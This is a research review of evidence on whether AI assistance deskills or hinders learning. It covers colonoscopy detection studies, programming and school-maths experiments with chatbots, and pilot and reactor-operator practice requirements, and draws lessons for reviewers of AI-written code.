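In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

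The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The last column compares the odds of finding one after AI was introduced with the odds before.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after v before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

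The experienced doctors found about as many polyps after using AI as before. Three of the six had lower rates at the end, and the other three had higher rates. The interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a modest loss is still possible, but a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but the gain did not clearly last. Their raw detection rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, but the rise almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the others counted for more in the raw average. These doctors also gained experience over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

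The trial neither confirms nor directly contradicts the Polish result. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it by the time of the final measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres. In a trial described in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, so a doctor who relied on it might become careless about looking for them.

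### A Japanese centre with AI in half its rooms

The closest parallel to the Polish set-up is Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and split patients equally between the rooms, so doctors could use AI in one room and work without it in another. The researchers followed the doctors for three years and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

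The researchers kept a running total of each group's results, so that a lasting change in performance would appear as a change in slope. Without AI, doctors who had started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25 percent continued to improve. Those who had started lower showed no significant change, and neither group declined.

This is evidence against the idea that alternating between AI and unaided work quickly makes doctors worse. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which might mask a small loss. The study also covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.)

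### Trainees and other clinicians

Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish trainees who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 35.5 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. This result runs against the concern that doctors who learn with AI might never develop the skill of finding polyps alone. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though many withdrawal times were missing. The researchers suggest that these doctors learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly from frequent alerts during training.

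The published interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, was calculated as if the 6,000 patients were independent, although only six doctors examined them. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14 to 36 percent. With that much variation, one unusually good trainee could account for much of the gap.

There is little direct evidence from other branches of medicine. Sánchez reviewed AI's effects on diagnosis across specialties, and only the Polish study, out of nine main studies, measured skill retention after AI use. The Norwegian and Japanese studies were not among the nine. Most of the other harms in the review involve deference, with clinicians following wrong advice while using AI.

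Clinicians are nonetheless worried. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a 2026 survey in which 77 percent of American physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey measured concern, so it doesn't show whether anyone's skills have declined.

### Which explanation fits best

Skill loss through lack of practice is the least likely explanation for the Polish result. The doctors performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the period after AI arrived, not many fewer than the 795 before. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. By contrast, the accountants in a 2018 study described by Scientific American had relied on an automated system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

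Reduced attention is more plausible, since a habit of waiting for the green box could form within weeks and fade soon after the AI was removed. That would fit both the Polish and Norwegian results. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation and cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. But reduced attention should also have affected the Japanese doctors, whose unaided detection did not fall.

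A change in patients or working conditions probably explains at least part of the fall, because the ADR was low on AI days too. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised the ADR by about 20 percent in relative terms. With the same patients and equally good doctors, the device would have raised the ADR from the original 28.4 percent to about 34 percent, but it was 25.3 percent on AI days.

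The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was about 13 percent higher on AI days than on other days, a smaller gap than the roughly 20 percent in that trial. If the doctors had become careless only when the AI was off, the gap should have been unusually large. But the sample is too small to rule out a larger gap, and AI may also have made doctors search less carefully while it was on.

The evidence therefore favours different patients or conditions as the main cause, perhaps with some loss of attention. Both letters recommend a popular remedy, regular practice with the AI off. But if AI did cause the whole decline, such practice didn't prevent it, because the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

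### A study that could separate the explanations

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. These would account for many differences between patients, but habits formed with AI could carry over into the period without it. A cleaner design would randomly assign doctors to a year of no AI, AI on half of their days, or AI on nearly all of them. Every doctor would work some days without AI, and patients would be allocated to doctors and days at random.

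The doctors would also take an unaided test every three months, using recorded colonoscopies in which experts had identified every visible polyp. The test would include recordings of healthy bowel to measure the false-alarm rate. The recordings would be equally difficult each time, so a change in patients could not affect the scores. Gan and Gan propose a similar combination of work records and repeated tests. At the end of the year, the researchers would remove the AI and follow the doctors for several more months.

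Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Test on recordings | Routine AI-off days | After AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | Scores fall in the AI groups, most with near-constant AI | ADR falls in the AI groups | Recovery takes renewed practice |
| Reduced attention | Scores hold up, because doctors concentrate during a test | ADR falls in the AI groups, with shorter withdrawal times or narrower eye movements | Recovery within days or weeks |
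| Different patients | No change | ADR moves equally in all three groups | No effect |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each group. They would need more than that because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. They would also need enough doctors that five of them could not produce most of the effect.

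## Programmers and students who learned with AI help

Most of the doctors in the colonoscopy studies could already find polyps by eye before they started using AI. Many future reviewers of AI-written code will have learned to program with AI help, so the main risk for them is never developing the skill in the first place. Several randomised experiments have tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them with something new.

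### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library, or package of ready-made code, for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

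All participants could search the web and read the instructions. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the researchers told participants to expect the quiz but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

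The AI group averaged about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the averages probably understate the time saved.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.738. The variance formula from the calculator studies gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.18 to 1.30, so the true effect could be small or very large. Anthropic reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. But 4.15 points out of 27 is a gap of about 15 percentage points, which fits better with the 65 percent that the company's chart shows for the group without AI.

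Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. An experienced engineer can therefore also have skills she hasn't yet developed when her work involves a tool that is new to her.

Shen and Tamkin also had to stop people in the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of those told to work without it used it anyway, and in the second about 25 percent did, despite firmer warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked for AI use with screen recordings. In experiments without such checks, some people in the comparison group may also have used AI.

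### The gap in debugging

The quiz tested three skills: debugging (identifying and diagnosing errors), code reading (telling what code does), and conceptual understanding of the ideas behind Trio. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and with so few questions on each skill, the order could be partly luck.

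Participants without AI may have scored better on the quiz because they fixed more errors. Both groups read plenty of code, but the median participant without AI ran into three errors and the median participant with AI only one. Some of these were typing slips that taught people little. Others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling an asynchronous function without the keyword that makes the program wait for it. People had to learn how the library works to fix these errors, and the quiz covered the same ideas. However, Shen and Tamkin did not vary the number of errors at random, so they could not confirm that fixing errors produced the better scores.

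If the explanation is right, it weakens the reason for doubting that Bainbridge's argument applies to software, which was that reading code all day might be enough practice. The AI users in this experiment read code and could explain it nearly as well as the others, but they were worse at finding errors in it. Likewise, a reviewer who read the payroll program would see the 80-hour threshold but would not learn from the code that it is wrong.

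A debugging quiz is the closest measure of checking skill in these experiments, but it differs from real review, where most of the code is sound and the reviewer has to decide which parts to suspect. The quiz produced no false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether the AI group would also have flagged more correct code as faulty.

### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they asked for. The table covers 24 of the 26.

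| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
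| Repeatedly asked the AI to find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as people who worked without AI. The 12 in the other rows averaged 33 percent. On these figures, the AI group's lower average comes entirely from people who handed either the writing or the debugging to the AI.

Spending more time did not help by itself. The people who kept asking the AI to find their errors took the longest and learned the least. Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. The two people who scored 86 percent began like those who had the AI write everything, and differed mainly in asking follow-up questions.

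The comparison can't show that asking questions caused the better scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who already half understands asynchronous code can ask a good conceptual question, but one who is lost may have to ask for a solution. The groups were also tiny, and Shen and Tamkin sorted the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring after seeing the scores, so some gap was inevitable.

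### When an agent edits the code directly

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, since a chat user at least has to write questions and move code into place. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a web game like tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot limited to generic snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

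The agent's users built more accurate games but understood them less, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Some of these questions were about which functions or page elements the code contained, which a reviewer could look up. The agent's users also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for. But they weren't clearly worse at predicting how the game would behave if a line changed, probably the task most like code review.

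Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the limited chatbot. People who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. Among people whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse, but this comparison is unreliable because students who matched the agent's accuracy while writing their own code were probably better programmers already.

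In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better. But among students who used the agent, the weaker ones handed in games as accurate as those of the stronger ones.

The students who understood least tended to paste the task description into the agent and accept its edits automatically. As with Shen and Tamkin's patterns, this may reflect the kind of student who works that way.

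### A plain chatbot and a safeguarded one in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes a much larger experiment. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help. Both the practice and exam counted towards their grades.

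The researchers assigned each of about 50 classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some pupils worked with only their notes and textbook. Others also had "GPT Base", a plain chatbot running GPT-4. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with two safeguards. Teachers had given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

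The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results as differences from the textbook group, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades. The table converts them to scores out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Bastani and colleagues report a 17 percent reduction in exam scores for pupils with GPT Base. This is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, with an interval from about 1 to 10 points. The practice scores of pupils with GPT Tutor had more than doubled, but these pupils did only about as well in the exam as those with textbooks. The interval for that difference, roughly −3 to 2 points, makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

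The experiment also provides some direct evidence about whether pupils checked the chatbot's work. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. They estimate that pupils with the chatbot scored about 36 points higher than pupils without it on problems it always solved correctly, but about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Many pupils evidently copied its mistakes. Most of them probably couldn't have caught the errors, since pupils with only a textbook scored 28 out of 100 on the same problems, but some may have deferred to the chatbot.

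Copying wrong answers does not seem to explain the poor exam results, because pupils did only slightly worse on the types of problem for which the chatbot's reasoning had been wrong. Bastani and colleagues therefore think that the pupils used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that practice requires. The experiment can't show how much each safeguard contributed, because GPT Tutor had both. The teachers' solutions would be hard to reproduce at work, where an engineer asks an AI for code because nobody has written it yet.

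### Adults who lost the AI after ten minutes

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension, and the AI disappeared after five problems.

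Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of persistence. The table shows the results on the three final problems, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Effect size | Skipped: AI group / control | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% / 11% | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) |
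| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% / 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Counting those who failed attention checks, they excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more capable people in the control group on average. The researchers acknowledged this, and in the second experiment they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The effect on solving fell by more than half, and the effect on skipping was no longer statistically significant.

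The evidence that AI help lowers unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up. Participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping and had less reason to persist than a paid reviewer has.

Part of the difference is probably practice that the AI group missed, since the control group had just solved a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget what they knew about fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

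In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, and those who reported not using the AI solved 89 percent. The three groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it may have missed differences in ability or motivation.

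Liu and colleagues asked the control group not to use AI. Shen and Tamkin's pilots suggest that some online participants ignore such requests. Anyone in the control group who secretly used a chatbot throughout would still have had it for the final problems, which could have raised the group's scores.

### When AI access improved learning

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in a carefully supervised experiment. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly allowed or banned AI in each of two parallel computer rooms, and staff watched for cheating. Students in the AI rooms had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, with no special instructions to protect learning.

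On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent (effect size 0.28). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (effect size 0.21). They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

Both experiments used GPT-4o, so the AI model can't explain why these students gained and Shen and Tamkin's programmers did not. Study time probably doesn't explain it either. Contractor and Reyes point out that in many experiments people with AI finish sooner and so study less, but their own two groups spent equally long, and Shen and Tamkin's differed by only about two minutes.

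The goal seems more important. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic, and paid them partly by performance. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish quickly, conditions closer to an ordinary working day. Of the students who used AI, 61 percent used it mainly to understand the topic and only 9 percent had it do the work for them. Those who had AI do the writing submitted better essays than the control group in the first session, but had no such advantage a week later.

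The tests also differed. A chatbot that explains gene editing supplies the kind of knowledge that a multiple-choice test on gene editing measures. Trio's users had to diagnose faults, which they may learn to do better from their own errors than from an explanation. That would explain why the two results differ, but nobody has run both kinds of test in the same experiment.

Dedicated AI tutors have also produced gains. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate courses. The students took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and then took a second test unaided. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those with no tutor, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors produced about the same gain.

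The tutors in this study saw each student's mistakes on the first test and planned the lesson around them. The students had no product to finish, so they had no work to hand over to the tutors. However, the students without a tutor spent the hour watching unrelated videos. The study therefore shows that an hour of AI tutoring is much better than no study, but not that it is better than an hour of practising alone, the comparison Bastani and colleagues made.

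*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial in which pupils who chatted with a supervised AI tutor later solved 66.2 percent of new problems, against 60.7 percent for those with human tutors alone. Human tutors who worked with the AI praised its questions for making pupils think. The trial had only 165 pupils, and Google developed the AI.

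Even when an AI tutor withholds answers, the choice of practice problems still matters. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, where all students had the same AI tutor and had to show effort before it would guide them. For half of the students, software also adjusted the difficulty of the next problem to their progress. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than the others. Because every student had the tutor, the study did not test whether they learned more than they would have without AI.

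In most of these experiments, people learned well when they used AI for explanations or hints and did the rest themselves. This agrees with the calculator research on trying to recall an answer before using the calculator. The weakness of this evidence is that people usually chose how to use the AI. GPT Tutor is the best test of a tool designed to impose good habits, and it prevented harm but did not improve exam scores.

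### People's own reports of their skills

Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but they are weak evidence of skill loss from AI. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Respondents became less confident that they could prove an AI's answers correct on harder problems. But each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, some of whom changed between surveys, and there was no comparison group. The drop in confidence might even be a good sign if people had noticed how often the AI was wrong.

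Developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they spent less time reading documentation and stepping through code line by line with a debugger. They also said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before. These answers describe what developers do, so they don't show whether using a debugger less has made them worse at finding faults.

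People can sometimes tell how much they have learned. Shen and Tamkin's AI group reported learning less than the other group, and Balepur and colleagues' agent users knew they understood their code less well. But the Turkish pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they had not.

### From an hour of learning to years of work

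Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within about an hour of participants first seeing Trio. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and the Turkish pupils took each exam in the same session as the practice. Only Contractor and Reyes waited as long as a week, and their result was positive. None of these experiments shows whether a programmer who learns with AI for three years ends up worse at checking code.

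The gap could grow, because someone who lets an AI handle every new library may never build the general knowledge that makes the next one easier to learn. It could also close, because a programmer who works with Trio for a year will meet its common errors many times. That depends on her fixing them herself instead of passing them to the AI, as the lowest-scoring group did.

Evidence from real jobs is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. Experienced lawyers may know enough to learn from a good draft, while beginners may just accept it. If the same is true of programmers, junior reviewers most need to learn from AI-written code but are least able to, which matters for how companies train them.

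The experiments also used AI systems that are now old. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish pupils' problems wrong, which gave attentive pupils some errors to find. With a system that is nearly always right, learners would copy fewer mistakes, but they would also have less reason to check its work and fewer chances to practise finding errors. No one in these experiments had to review a mixture of sound and faulty AI work, so the effect on checking skill can only be inferred from quizzes and exams.

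## Practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators

Airline pilots work with automation for their whole careers, far longer than any of the programming experiments lasted. Regulators also require pilots and nuclear reactor operators to have done a minimum amount of recent hands-on work to stay qualified.

### What sixteen pilots could still do by hand

On a modern airliner, the autopilot steers, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer follows the programmed route. When pilots fly by hand, a display called the flight director shows them which way to steer.

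Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Each flew for several hours with different parts of the automation switched off, beside a copilot who followed orders but gave no advice.

The pilots mostly retained their ability to fly by hand. On arrivals without autopilot or flight director, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 7 times out of 48, compared with 4 out of 48 under full automation. That difference could be due to chance, even though only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way. They had more trouble with partial automation. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 with the flight director and autothrottle on, compared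 with twice with both off.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer. All had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no significant navigation errors.

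Casner and colleagues could not measure how much skill the 747 pilots had lost, because they had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had kept practising. They describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that did measure loss. Pilots in that experiment trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. Their hand control barely faded, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculation deteriorated significantly. The 747 pilots' results fit that pattern, so skill loss is a likely explanation.

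### Noticing a fault and still following it

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots three false instrument readings, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| False reading | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
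| Heading | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Most students with a rigged calculator gave no sign of noticing small errors, whereas nearly every pilot noticed these faults. The pilots had trouble working out what was wrong and acting on it in time. All five who didn't check another altimeter strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In the airspeed failure, no instrument showed the correct speed, and 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off. Eight set it off at least four times.

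Some of these pilots may have deferred to an instrument they already doubted, like the good estimators who accepted a calculator's false answers. Others may have noticed the problem too late, since the counts don't show whether pilots spoke up before or after they strayed. An engineer who suspects a code change usually has more time than a pilot, but she still has to find the fault, which seven pilots never managed with the heading error.

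Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only 16 pilots, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep their navigation skills by actively following what the computer does. If so, attentive review could be useful practice for engineers. But the correlation can't establish that following the computer preserves skill, because less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse. The researchers doubt that people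 can easily learn to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

### Recent practice as a predictor of skill

Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline for *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), and published the results with colleagues in 2010. The pilots flew a simulated approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They had all just passed their annual licence check, yet an examiner rated 22 percent of them only "tolerable", meaning safe enough but not an example to others.

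Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation between approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after adjusting for total flying hours. Total hours had no detectable link with any measure of performance. Ebbatson compared recent practice with roughly 70 measures and found 12 significant links, when chance alone would produce about four, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single correlation.

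In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

Neither study shows that practice caused the better flying. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often, and airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random. But both results suggest employers shouldn't assume that long experience keeps a skill current.

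These results seem less reassuring about hand control than those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation from the approach path, which can reveal a smaller decline. Hand control probably fades without practice, but less than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

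### What the American regulator asked for

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in service and in training. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA could not tell whether pilots were doing so. Only two of the nine randomly selected airlines its auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it.

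Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, despite the alert. One of them restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Asking pilots how much they practise does not reliably show whether they practise enough. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. According to the Inspector General, 80 percent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where a 4 met the FAA's standard. Some may have overestimated how much they practised, and others may have flown by hand with the flight director on, which is easier than using the basic instruments alone.

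Official tests had a similar weakness. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that during them most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can." Such a test mostly measures performance with the tool, as a mathematics test does when pupils may use calculators.

The main change since then is a training rule that the FAA published in November 2013, with compliance due by 2019. It requires pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including arrivals, departures and recovery from a stall. They must also train for a loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that led to a stall warning for 15 of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study. The rule is stronger than the 2013 alert because airlines have to follow it, but the FAA can't tell from simulator sessions how much pilots fly by hand on passenger flights.

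The Inspector General also recommended measures of how well pilots monitor automation, which airlines could use in training and evaluation. The FAA agreed to write guidance on monitoring duties but rejected basing training on such measures.

### The practice floors

An airline pilot in the United States may not serve without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, as Gan and Gan note. The rules for reactor operators, in the Code of Federal Regulations, are more demanding:

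| Requirement | What a power-reactor operator must do |
|---|---|
| Recent work | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter |
| Return after a lapse | 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a full plant tour and shift handovers |
| Tests | An operating test every year, and a written exam in each training cycle of up to two years |
| Practice for specific events | 12 types every year and 15 more every two years, where they apply to the plant |

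The minimum shifts total 56 or 60 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time quarter. The yearly list includes starting up the plant, losing reactor coolant and losing electrical power. The two-year list includes the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can practise these events on a simulator. A plant may replace the standard lists with its own training programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it.

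These rules were in force in August 2026, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is revising 47 of its regulations, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One of its largest proposals, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend eight parts of the code, but not the part on operators' licences.

### Whether the floors preserve skill

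None of these studies compared people just above a minimum practice requirement with people just below it, so there is no direct evidence that three landings or seven shifts are enough. A minimum guarantees some recent work, but that work preserves a skill only if it exercises that skill and the person does enough of it.

The airline rule looks weak both in what it requires pilots to practice and in how often. Pilots usually fly takeoffs and landings by hand, so the rule mainly covers the skills that held up best in Casner and colleagues' experiment. A pilot can meet it without navigating by beacon or diagnosing a faulty instrument. It also requires only about one takeoff and landing a month, so pilots with as little practice as Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul group could meet it.

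Some other aviation rules fit the research better. American pilots can fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying by instruments, which demands more thinking. Casner and colleagues link these limits to early research on how quickly pilots forget. That research supports a shorter limit for instrument flying, but an experiment with a single four-month break can't show that six months is the right one.

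The nuclear rules are better designed because they require more than time on shift. An operator on a quiet shift may get little practice with emergencies, the problem Bainbridge described, so the rules require separate emergency practice. The annual test then checks whether the operator can still perform. But a pass shows only that someone met the minimum standard that day, as Ebbatson's "tolerable" pilots had done just before their simulator exercise.

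Nuclear plants may already have the data to test their minimum practice requirement. They must keep exam answers and evaluation results until an operator's licence comes up for renewal, and applicants for renewal must report roughly how many hours they have operated the plant. Researchers could check whether operators who work more shifts score higher, and whether the benefit levels off near that minimum. They would have to account for differences in jobs, since an operator with few shifts may be a manager who spends the rest of the week on related work.

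### Features that could carry over to desk work

The most useful feature of the nuclear rules is that they require separate practice for rare problems. A software company could do this more cheaply than a power plant, because an engineer can look for faults in a copy of real code without endangering anyone. The faults would have to be unpredictable. The Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA experiment suggesting that pilots' responses to scripted training events may not carry over to real flights. Likewise, a reviewer who practises only on familiar bugs may get better at the exercise but not at reviewing real code.

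Supervised work would also suit reviewers returning from long leave or a management job. There is no particular reason to require 40 hours of it outside a control room, but some supervision is sensible because people may not realise how much skill they have lost. An employer could also test returning reviewers without the AI and use the results to decide when they are ready to review alone.

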